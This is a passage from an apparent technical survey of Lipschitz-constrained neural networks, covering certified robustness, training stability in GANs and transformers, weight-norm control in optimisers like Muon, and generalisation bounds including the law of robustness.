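On CIFAR-10, the gap between LiResNet and smoothing narrows as the radius grows. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared the two, using a separately tuned network for most radii. At a radius of 0.25, LiResNet's CRA was 69.5%, and smoothing with a diffusion model reached 79.3%. At radius 1 they were almost level, at 35.1% and 35.5%, but LiResNet's clean accuracy was 68.1% and smoothing's was 81.5%. The best smoothing CRA at radius 1 was 39.8%, from a method with a clean accuracy of 56.1%.

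LipNeXt has probably not overtaken smoothing at a radius of 0.25 either. Its best CIFAR-10 network has a CRA of 81.7% at 0.141 and 68.6% at 0.282, so its CRA at 0.25 is likely a little above 70%.

Smoothing is more accurate but takes more computation, since it needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, while a Lipschitz network needs one. Researchers also usually accept a 0.1% chance that a smoothing certificate is wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

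### Comparison with accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between its CRA and its accuracy under attack. Hu, Leino and colleagues measured both for LiResNet on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks:

- at 36/255, CRA was 78.1% and accuracy under attack 82.3%
- at 72/255, they were 66.6% and 76.4%
- at 108/255, they were 53.5% and 69.6%.

The true value is therefore known to within about 4 points at the smallest radius but only to within 16 at the largest. Better certificates could narrow that gap without changing the network.

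LipNeXt's CRA of 81.7% does not show that it is more robust than the adversarially trained model for which Brau and colleagues cite 74% accuracy under attack. The 74% almost certainly refers to the standard L-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows L2 changes up to about 12 times as large as LipNeXt's certified radius.

Lai and colleagues tested BRONet against L-infinity attacks. At 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%, far below 74%. Methods designed for L-infinity certificates do better at this distance, certifying about 35% of images, but their clean accuracy is only around 50%. At 2/255, BRONet classified 68.8% of images correctly under attack, compared with 65.9% for the best L-infinity method in the comparison. But that method also certified 62.7% of images, while BRONet's L2 certificates prove little about L-infinity changes of this size.

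### Certificates for semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel in an image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents the first Lipschitz networks that train efficiently on this task. Each pixel has its own class scores, so the margin theorem gives each pixel its own certified radius.

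A separate certificate for each pixel would be needlessly pessimistic about the whole image, because one perturbation has to change all the pixels at once. The Lipschitz bound limits the movement of all the scores together. To flip a set of pixels with radii R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, an attacker with an L2 limit of ε must satisfy

R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε².

Suppose 1,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.05 and the limit is 0.1. The attacker might be able to flip any one pixel, but each flip uses 0.05² = 0.0025 of a total of 0.1² = 0.01, so at most four can flip together.

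To find the worst case for an image, one sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the sum exceeds ε². Pixels that are already wrong have a radius of zero. This gives the certified pixel accuracy, a guaranteed minimum for the share of correctly classified pixels. It limits how many pixels can be wrong but doesn't identify them. One can also run the calculation in reverse to find how large a perturbation would have to be to push accuracy below a chosen level.

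Both calculations need the correct labels, which aren't available when the network is in use. Massena and colleagues therefore also certify stability, the share of pixels whose predicted class can't change. The certificate can cover a single object, for example by guaranteeing that all but a fixed number of its pixels keep their predicted class.

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they certified a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at an L2 radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Both radii are very small for images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A change of either size, if spread evenly, would alter each value by far less than one grey level. Prediction and certification together took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100 processor.

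SegCertify, a smoothing method for segmentation, took about a minute per image. With 80 runs of the network it certified 83.1% at a radius of 0.1, and with 120 runs it certified 84.8% at 0.17. With only 60 runs it did worse than the Lipschitz network, certifying 53.5% and 38.9% at those radii. Because SegCertify was slow, Massena and colleagues tested it on 100 images but tested the Lipschitz network on the whole test set, so differences of a point or two mean little.

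Smoothing's advantage at 0.17 probably comes from the more accurate, unconstrained network it uses. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, on small photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did, at which point it was about 2,000 times slower.

Such a guarantee can still be weak. Massena and colleagues certified a network that marks polyps in endoscopy images and runs in about 0.05 seconds, fast enough for use during an examination. They showed that an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.1 could make it miss at most 61% of polyp pixels. The network would therefore find at least 39% of them, which would hardly reassure a surgeon. At a limit of 0.3, the bound on missed pixels was 87%.

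## Do Lipschitz constraints make training more stable?

Limiting the size of a network's weight matrices often makes training more stable, most recently in experiments on language models. But keeping the whole network's Lipschitz constant small can also make the network learn much less.

Claims about stability are easy to confuse because three different properties are called "Lipschitz". In the table, f(x, w) is the output of a network with input x and weights w, and ℓ(w) is its training loss.

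| Property | Inequality | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Network Lipschitz in its input | ‖f(x, w) − f(y, w)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ | robustness certificates, Wasserstein critics |
| Network Lipschitz in its weights | ‖f(x, w) − f(x, v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ | limits on how far one update can move the output, private training |
| Loss with a Lipschitz gradient | ‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖ | standard proofs that gradient descent converges |

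The single-weight network f = wx has slope w in x, so it is 1-Lipschitz in its input if w is between −1 and 1. Its slope in w is x, which no limit on w can reduce. With the squared loss ½(wx − y)², the gradient in w is x(wx − y), so β = x². For x = 10, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in w by 1 − 100η, so training diverges if η is above 0.02, however small w is.

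A loss can also be Lipschitz without having a Lipschitz gradient. The slope of |w| never exceeds 1 in size, but it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. On this loss, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, starting from 0.05, alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. ReLU networks have similar jumps in slope. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, therefore prove that their optimiser converges when the loss is Lipschitz in the weights and doesn't curve downwards too sharply, without assuming a Lipschitz gradient.

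The output's sensitivity to the weights depends partly on each layer's sensitivity to its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) points out that a change to an early layer's weights reaches the output through all the later layers. Suppose every layer is 1-Lipschitz and maps zero to zero, and every input has length at most 1. Then changing one weight matrix by ΔW moves the output by at most ‖ΔW‖, and changing 50 matrices by that much each moves it by at most 50‖ΔW‖.

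### How gradients pass through the layers

During backpropagation, each linear layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its weight matrix. The transpose has the same singular values as the matrix, so gradients grow or shrink with depth much as distances do. Fifty layers that each scale the gradient by a factor of 1.5 make it about 6 × 10⁸ times larger. With a factor of 0.9, only about 0.5% of the gradient is left, and a learning rate that suits the last layer is about 200 times too small for the first. Orthogonal layers keep the gradient's length the same at any depth.

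ReLU can make gradients vanish even when the weight matrices are orthogonal. If the gradient is spread evenly over each layer's neurons and half of them are off, its norm falls to about 71% of its previous value at each layer. After 50 layers, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its original value. The MaxMin activation avoids this loss.

Ordinary networks deal with the same problem by using residual layers, normalisation layers that rescale the activations, and larger initial weights to make up for ReLU. These methods already work well, so a Lipschitz constraint has to be judged against them.

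A limit on gradients also helps with private training, which aims to stop a model from revealing individual training examples. The usual method adds noise to the gradients in an amount that depends on how large a gradient a single example can produce. Developers normally enforce a maximum by clipping each example's gradient. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative by Béthune and others, who limit the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights and calculate the maximum gradient length layer by layer before seeing any data. In the network above, with inputs of length at most 1, cross-entropy can't give any weight matrix a gradient longer than √2. If most gradients are much shorter than the calculated maximum, this method adds more noise than necessary.

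### Why Wasserstein GANs need the constraint

An early use of Lipschitz constraints in training was in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces images and a second network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the second network's gradient. If the second network perfectly separates real from generated images, its output can become almost flat around the generated ones, leaving the generator almost no gradient to follow.

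In 2017 Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the second network with a critic, which gives each image a score instead of a probability. The critic learns to maximise the average score of real images minus that of generated ones. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, introduced in the earlier section on building networks. This is the average distance the generated images must move to become the real ones, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. Without the constraint, the difference has no maximum, because doubling every score doubles the difference.

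Suppose all the real images are at position 0 on a line and all the generated ones are at position 5. The best 1-Lipschitz critic is f(x) = −x, which scores the real images 5 higher than the generated ones. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so the generator gets an equally strong gradient whether its images are 5 or 0.5 away from the real ones.

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the constraint by clipping every weight to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01. This makes the critic Lipschitz, but the constant is hard to control. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 has a spectral norm of 10, but if the entries have random signs, the norm is only about 0.6.

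Later the same year, Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. They added λ(‖∇F(x)‖ − 1)² to the loss of the critic F, at random points on the lines between real and generated images. The target is 1 because the best critic has a slope of 1 along the line between any real image and a generated image matched to it in the best pairing. The penalty acts only at the sampled points, so it doesn't guarantee a bound on the slope elsewhere. It also takes extra computation because training has to differentiate through a gradient.

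In 2018 Miyato and colleagues switched to spectral normalisation, which directly limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix. Because the weights change little between updates, each estimate of the norm can start from the previous one and needs only about one round of power iteration. If the estimates are accurate, the limit holds for all inputs.

Newhouse and colleagues note that Miyato and colleagues chose not to push all the singular values towards 1, because doing so limits the information the singular values can carry. But a critic whose singular values are small, apart from the largest, may not reach the maximum slope it is permitted. In the experiment by Anil and colleagues described earlier, a ReLU critic with spectral normalisation found less than half the true distance. This underestimate matters less for training a generator, which mainly needs a direction to move in.

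### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to constrain because of attention. An attention layer replaces each token, such as a word or part of an image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. It computes the weights by applying a softmax to the dot products between tokens.

Suppose there are three tokens, the numbers t, s and −s, and the layer uses them without any weight matrices. When t is 0, all three get equal weight and the first token's output is 0. Raising t slightly moves weight from −s to s. The amount of weight that moves grows with s, and so does the gap between the two values. The slope at t = 0 is therefore

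(1 + 2s²)/3.

This is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because s has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021 for every L_p distance. If the tokens have limited length, the constant is finite.

Transformers usually limit the length of tokens with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation. But this step can be very steep. It maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which stretches the distance between the two points a thousandfold. In practice, implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which makes the slope finite but large.

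Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. Distant tokens then get so little weight that their large values barely affect the output. In the three-token example, the slope for s = 10 falls from 67 to 1.00. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for this L2 attention gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

LipsFormer (2023) replaces all the problematic parts of a transformer. It compares tokens by the angle between them, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and scales down each residual block's contribution. However, it doesn't constrain the weight matrices during training, so its Lipschitz constant can still grow.

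*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query token when the other tokens are fixed, for any number of tokens. The output also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the other tokens.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers whose weight matrices stay below a fixed norm throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and changed the other parts so that the whole network has a bound:

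- Each residual layer computes ((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x), where N is the number of layers. This is 1-Lipschitz if the block is.
- Attention divides the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Dot products of random vectors grow like √d, but those of aligned vectors grow like d. With this scaling, attention has a fixed Lipschitz bound as long as the tokens stay within a limited size.
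- The activation function is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its largest slope, 1.1289.

They measured distance as the root mean square change in the values of the token that changes most, and rescaled the spectral norms to match. Their bounds therefore cannot be compared directly with the L2 bounds of image classifiers.

The table gives results for networks with 145 million parameters that predict the next token in internet text. The baseline is a heavily tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model.

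| Network | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

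The network with a bound of 10 gets barely half as many tokens right as the baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to train on four times as many tokens and let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for certification.

The bound grows so quickly because the blocks' constants multiply. Two weight matrices of norm 8 in one block can stretch distances by 8 × 8 / 1.13, or about 57. The bound for attention also depends on how large the activations could be, and that limit grows from block to block. In practice, the largest activation in the most accurate constrained network was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, about 900 times smaller than in the baseline. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore probably far below 10²⁶⁴.

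The weight limits stabilised training. The modified network lacked the usual stabilisers, such as layer normalisation, so it diverged unless its weights were limited. The limits kept training stable even when the network's Lipschitz bound was enormous, so the stability apparently came from limiting each matrix rather than from a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

Small Lipschitz bounds hurt performance less on an easier task. A transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. But the two used different optimisers, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

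Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Controlling weight norms in language-model training

Much of the recent work on weight norms concerns the optimiser Muon. Liu and colleagues say developers have used it to train the large language models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, sets all the singular values of that average to about 1 and multiplies the result by the learning rate to get the update. This limits how far each update can change the matrix.

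Limiting each update doesn't limit the matrix itself, because the updates can add up. Ten thousand updates with a learning rate of 0.02 could raise the spectral norm by as much as 200. Weight decay can prevent this, but Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) note in *Muown* that weight decay shrinks all directions equally and can slow early training. In a language model with 500 million parameters, they found that the spectral norm rose in step with the length of the matrix's longest row, and that freezing the row lengths stopped the steady growth. Their optimiser therefore learns the row lengths separately. Models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters made better predictions when trained with it than with Muon.

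Liu and colleagues blame the growth on the way Muon treats weak directions. If the averaged gradient has singular values 3, 0.5 and 0.001, Muon changes them all to 1, so the weakest direction gets as large an update as the strongest. Their optimiser instead caps singular values at a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the same gradient would give an update with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.001.

They compared Muon with the new method on language models with 491 million to 1.63 billion parameters. At a high learning rate, the spectral norms in the 613-million-parameter model reached 300 to 400 with Muon but stayed below 10 with the new method. At the highest rate they tried, Muon failed to converge for any of the three model sizes, while the new method remained stable. The two performed about equally well with well-chosen learning rates, so the main benefit of the new method was a wider choice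 of learning rates.

Other experiments support limiting the updates. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) reports more stable training and better final performance than with standard optimisers. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies models that store each weight matrix as a product AB of two smaller ones, which makes norms harder to control. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the product unchanged, but a later update to B then has ten times the effect. In a model with 94 million parameters, the norms exploded with AdamW but stayed bounded when the paper's method limited how much each update could change AB.

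Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, limit both the updates and the weights. They rescale every weight matrix to a fixed spectral norm at each step and choose the update that reduces the loss fastest without changing this norm. Unlike an orthogonal constraint, this leaves the smaller singular values free to vary.

On a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the new optimiser reached AdamW's final loss in 19% fewer steps, and Muon reached it in 12% fewer. But each of the new optimiser's steps took 11% longer than Muon's. Multiplying steps by time per step gives a total time about 8% below AdamW's for the new optimiser and about 10% below for Muon, so the stricter constraint saved steps but not time compared with Muon. A simpler version that only rescales the weights before each Muon update took 1% longer per step than Muon. It averaged 56.2%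 on a set of language tests, compared with 56.4% for the full method and 55.3% for Muon.

The constraint may matter more in very deep networks. When Xie and colleagues extended the model from 28 to 200 layers, AdamW's loss spiked frequently, while their optimiser trained most stably and reached the lowest loss. These models still use normalisation layers and ordinary residual connections, so the limits on individual matrices don't give a useful Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

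A fixed norm may be stricter than necessary. *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) removes the part of each Muon update that points along the existing weights, but lets the overall size of the matrix grow. If the weights have length 100 and an update of length 1 is at right angles to them, their length rises only to 100.005. In long training runs, MuonGS predicted text better than MuonH, which controls the norm more strictly. On dense models, which use all their weights for every token, it reached the same loss with up to about 15% fewer tokens, by the paper's estimate.

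### Underfitting and low-precision arithmetic

The poor accuracy of the transformer with a bound of 10 fits a wider pattern. Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training images. A network can therefore train without loss spikes and still learn too little. Because a network that hardly changes during training is also stable, comparisons of stability should include final accuracy and training time.

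Smaller activations could make it easier to train with low-precision numbers, which save memory and time. In the transformer experiment, the baseline's largest activation was 148,480, which is above the standard 16-bit format's maximum of 65,504. The constrained network's largest activation was 160, which would fit even in a common 8-bit format with a maximum of 448. Newhouse and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic for the matrix multiplications in their linear layers, but they leave training and running whole networks at low precision to future work.

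But a Lipschitz penalty doesn't guarantee numerical stability. Hu and colleagues had to train LiResNet on ImageNet in 32-bit arithmetic because values occasionally overflowed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range but fewer significant digits than float16. LiResNet estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product in its loss. LipNeXt, which keeps its matrices orthogonal instead, trained stably in bfloat16. The two networks also differ in other ways, so orthogonality may not be the reason.

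## Do Lipschitz constraints improve generalisation?

Lipschitz constraints can narrow the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data, but the evidence that they raise accuracy on new data is much weaker. A network that classifies 100% of training images and 90% of test images correctly has a gap of 10 percentage points. If a constraint lowers these figures to 82% and 80%, the gap shrinks to 2 points, but the network misclassifies twice as many test images.

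### A bound built from margins and layer norms

The best-known theoretical link between Lipschitz constants and generalisation comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They proved that, with high probability over the choice of n training examples, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + about B · R / (γ · √n).

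This version leaves out logarithmic factors and a small term for unrepresentative samples, and assumes that every input has length B. The quantity R is the network's spectral complexity. For k layers with 1-Lipschitz activations, it is

R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_k) · [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_k/s_k)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Each s is the spectral norm of a layer, so the first factor is the familiar product bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each b measures how far the layer's matrix is from a reference matrix chosen before training, by summing the lengths of the rows of their difference. The reference can be zero or, for a residual network, the identity.

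A larger γ shrinks the second term of the bound but counts more training examples as errors. As with certified radii, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't tighten the bound. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without this normalisation would be invalid.

### How the norms and the margin enter the proof

Training can choose from infinitely many networks, but many of them give almost the same outputs on the training inputs. Bartlett and colleagues therefore calculate the covering number, which is the smallest number of networks needed for every allowed network to be within a distance ε of at least one of them. The smaller this number is, the fewer chances training has to fit the data by luck.

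To build the list, they replace each layer's matrix with a nearby one from a finite set. This causes a small error, which later layers can amplify. An error of 0.01 can grow to 0.38 through nine later layers with spectral norms of 1.5, but cannot grow if their norms are 1. A larger product of norms therefore requires a finer set of matrices, and a larger b requires more matrices at the same precision. The logarithm of the covering number is at most about B²nR²/ε².

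A larger margin allows a coarser list. The proof replaces the error count with a loss that falls linearly from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of γ. Doubling γ halves the slope of this loss, so the scores on the list can be twice as inaccurate. A standard argument then turns the covering number into a limit on the gap, and this limit is proportional to R/γ.

### What remains when every layer is 1-Lipschitz

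If every layer is orthogonal, the product of the spectral norms is 1 at any depth, but the other factor remains. An orthogonal matrix of width w has w rows of length 1, so with a reference of zero, b = w and

R = k^(3/2) · w.

For ten layers of width 1,000, R is about 31,600. With 50,000 training inputs of length 1 and a margin of 0.2, the second term of the bound is about 700. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Bringing the term below 1 would take at least 25 billion training inputs.

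The bound could be much smaller if training moved the matrices only slightly from a well-chosen reference. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the complexity of this class of networks must grow with the product of the spectral norms. Their lower bound doesn't include the factor that depends on distance from the reference, so a better proof might reduce that factor.

### Why a Lipschitz constant alone is not enough

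A 1-Lipschitz function can still label a huge number of points arbitrarily. On a grid of points spaced 0.5 apart in a unit cube, it can score each point 0.25 or −0.25 in any combination, because neighbouring scores differ by at most 0.5. With three points along each side, the grid has 9 points in two dimensions, 59,049 in ten and about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The labels of some points can't be used to predict the others, so the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary function of this kind grows exponentially with the input dimension.

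Béthune and colleagues proved that for 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set of inputs, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the training set grows. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee. However, the theorem doesn't give a useful rate. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring training points takes about 2^d times as many points.

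Their second guarantee concerns classifiers that abstain when the score is between −m and m. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. For 1-Lipschitz functions, the VC dimension is finite when m is above zero, however large the network is, and infinite when m is zero. But their upper bound on it grows like (3/m)^d.

A large 1-Lipschitz network still seems able to overfit an image dataset of realistic size, although Béthune and colleagues conclude that a suitable margin removes this risk however large the network is. Their 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-100 had a gap of about 99 points between training and test accuracy, because no network can predict random labels on new images better than chance (1%). LipNeXt also lost certified accuracy at larger radii when its developers enlarged it without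 adding data.

### Do the bounds predict which networks generalise?

A vacuous bound could still be useful if networks with a lower bound had smaller generalisation gaps, and the first results were promising. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. Both the Lipschitz constant, measured as the product of spectral norms, and the gap were higher with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but when divided by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller with random labels. During training, the Lipschitz constant kept growing after the gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

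A much larger comparison gave the opposite result. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three settings for each of seven hyperparameters, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained the networks to about the same low loss, then used a rank correlation to compare more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if a measure puts the networks in the same order as their gaps and −1 if it reverses the order.

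| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral bound, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues | −0.54 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.26 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.12 |
| Path norm, based on products of weights along paths through the network | 0.37 |
| Best sharpness measure, based on how easily changes to the weights raise the error | 0.48 |

A correlation of −0.54 means that in about 77% of pairs, the network with the higher spectral bound had the smaller gap. The correlation was negative for each of the seven choices and strongest for depth, at −0.91. Adding layers increased the spectral measure, but the deeper networks generalised better. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also tended to reduce the gap while increasing the norms.

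The result shows that the spectral bound is a poor way to choose between ordinary networks, but not that imposing a Lipschitz constraint would widen the gap, since these networks had no such constraint. Jiang and colleagues also warn that comparisons between true and random labels can mislead because they change the dataset artificially. This may explain why the earlier results looked better.

Other measures have similar problems. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 of them across many training conditions and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one condition. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

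Part of the problem may be that the margin bound relies on uniform convergence, which limits the largest gap between training and test error of any network in a set. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where this gives no useful guarantee, even if the set contains only networks that gradient descent produces. Every network in the set can have a test error below 1% while the best guarantee from uniform convergence still allows a gap of more than 99%. These examples don't rule out a useful bound for Lipschitz-constrained networks, but they are a reason not to expect one from refining the formula for R alone.

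### How Lipschitz constants change without a constraint

Ordinary networks become steeper as they train. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a small synthetic dataset and found that the steepest slope at the training points grew 63-fold in a network of width 256 and 40-fold in one of width 65,536. The slopes grew under both squared error and cross-entropy loss, so cross-entropy rewarding larger scores isn't the only cause. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) derives a theory of how the product bound changes during training, and the theory predicts that the bound grows without limit near convergence.

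Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The networks' slopes rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. The test loss followed the same pattern, which is known as double descent. There are few ways for a network that is barely large enough to fit all the points, and a larger network can fit them more smoothly.

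Wrong labels also make a network steeper, as long as it can still fit them. When Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the slopes increased with the share of shuffled labels until there was more noise than the network could memorise, and then decreased. Very wide networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

### The universal law of robustness

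Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth fitting requires many parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d-dimensional inputs, and its training error is clearly below the noise level. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

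If a network with 10,000 parameters fits 10,000 examples whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 32. With 100,000 parameters the minimum is 10, and it falls to 1 only at 10 million. In classical theory, about n parameters are enough to fit n examples, so fitting them smoothly takes d times as many, where d is the input dimension.

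The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, meaning variation that the input can't predict, and the network fits part of it. The theorem measures the fit by squared error.
- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the output changes smoothly with them. Without a limit on size, a single parameter could encode an enormous list of functions.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over nearly all of them. This is true of high-dimensional Gaussians and spheres, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

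The proof resembles the covering argument above. Suppose the labels are random, each 1 or −1. On the sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant, so it can't be close to 1 on one large region and close to −1 on another. At least one of the two regions has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that a fixed function fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

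Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that stores every training point and its label, and places a bump of the right height at each point. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, or about 10 million in the example, so no general law of this form could require many more.

### Does the law explain why larger models do better?

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that it might, but they call their estimates for real data highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, because images fill only a small part of pixel space. For handwritten digits, they estimate that a network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly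 trained networks of the time.

LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at two billion parameters. This is consistent with this estimate but hardly tests it, because larger networks often do better for other reasons. The law also covers only the training data. The bump function from the proof has a small Lipschitz constant and fits every training label, but each bump has a radius of 1, and a new random point on the sphere is about 1.41 away from every training point. The function therefore outputs 0 for nearly all new inputs, whatever their labels. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network failed in a similar way. It was large enough to fit its training images smoothly but did much worse on test images.

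Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit either. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work showing that random-feature models, which train only the last layer, can remain non-robust at every size. Many parameters also aren't always necessary, because one can stop training before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that earlier experiments had confirmed that early stopping helps.

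How many parameters a smooth fit needs also depends heavily on the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption. According to Peter, the minimum Lipschitz constant for arbitrary bounded inputs is only about √(n/p). In the example with 100,000 parameters, the minimum falls from 10 to 0.3, which is hardly a restriction.

Peter proves that the original law still holds for some inputs with more frequent extreme values than a Gaussian, provided the model's complexity is at most 61 times the number of examples. Complexity here is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor. In the example, the limit is at most about 610,000 parameters, far fewer than the 10 million needed for a Lipschitz constant of 1. Above the limit, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant can be much lower, and Peter shows that for some inputs this weaker guarantee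 is unavoidable in very large models. The claim that robustness requires nd parameters therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has verified for photographs.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had shown, using a specially constructed activation, that some limit is necessary for three layers.

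### Less memorised noise, but not always higher accuracy

The law implies that a network with its Lipschitz constant fixed at 1 can't memorise much noise if it has far fewer than nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke use this to bound the generalisation gap by about L · √(p/(nd)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With L = 1 and 100,000 parameters, the bound in the example is 0.1, whereas the usual estimate of √(p/n) is 3.2, which is vacuous.

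But the gap is small partly because the function can hardly vary. On a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the output of a 1-Lipschitz function typically differs from its average by only about 0.03. Such a function can separate two classes by a wide margin only if they form distinct clusters, which the theorem permits, and otherwise it underfits.

Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These networks also underfitted when the loss strongly favoured large margins, though their generalisation gap was small even with few images. Changing the loss to favour accuracy widened the gap, and closing it then took more images. An unconstrained network had a large gap, but its validation accuracy was roughly what the constrained networks approached as their loss put more weight on accuracy. The smaller gap therefore came largely from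 fitting the training data less closely.

A Lipschitz constraint is most likely to improve test performance when a network would otherwise fit its data very unevenly. Khromov and Singh found that enforcing a Lipschitz limit could reduce the peak in test loss among networks just large enough to fit the training set. Much wider networks become smoother without a constraint, and Khromov and Singh suggest this may be why explicit Lipschitz regularisation has had little practical impact outside a few specialised areas.

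## What does an L_p ball get wrong about similarity?

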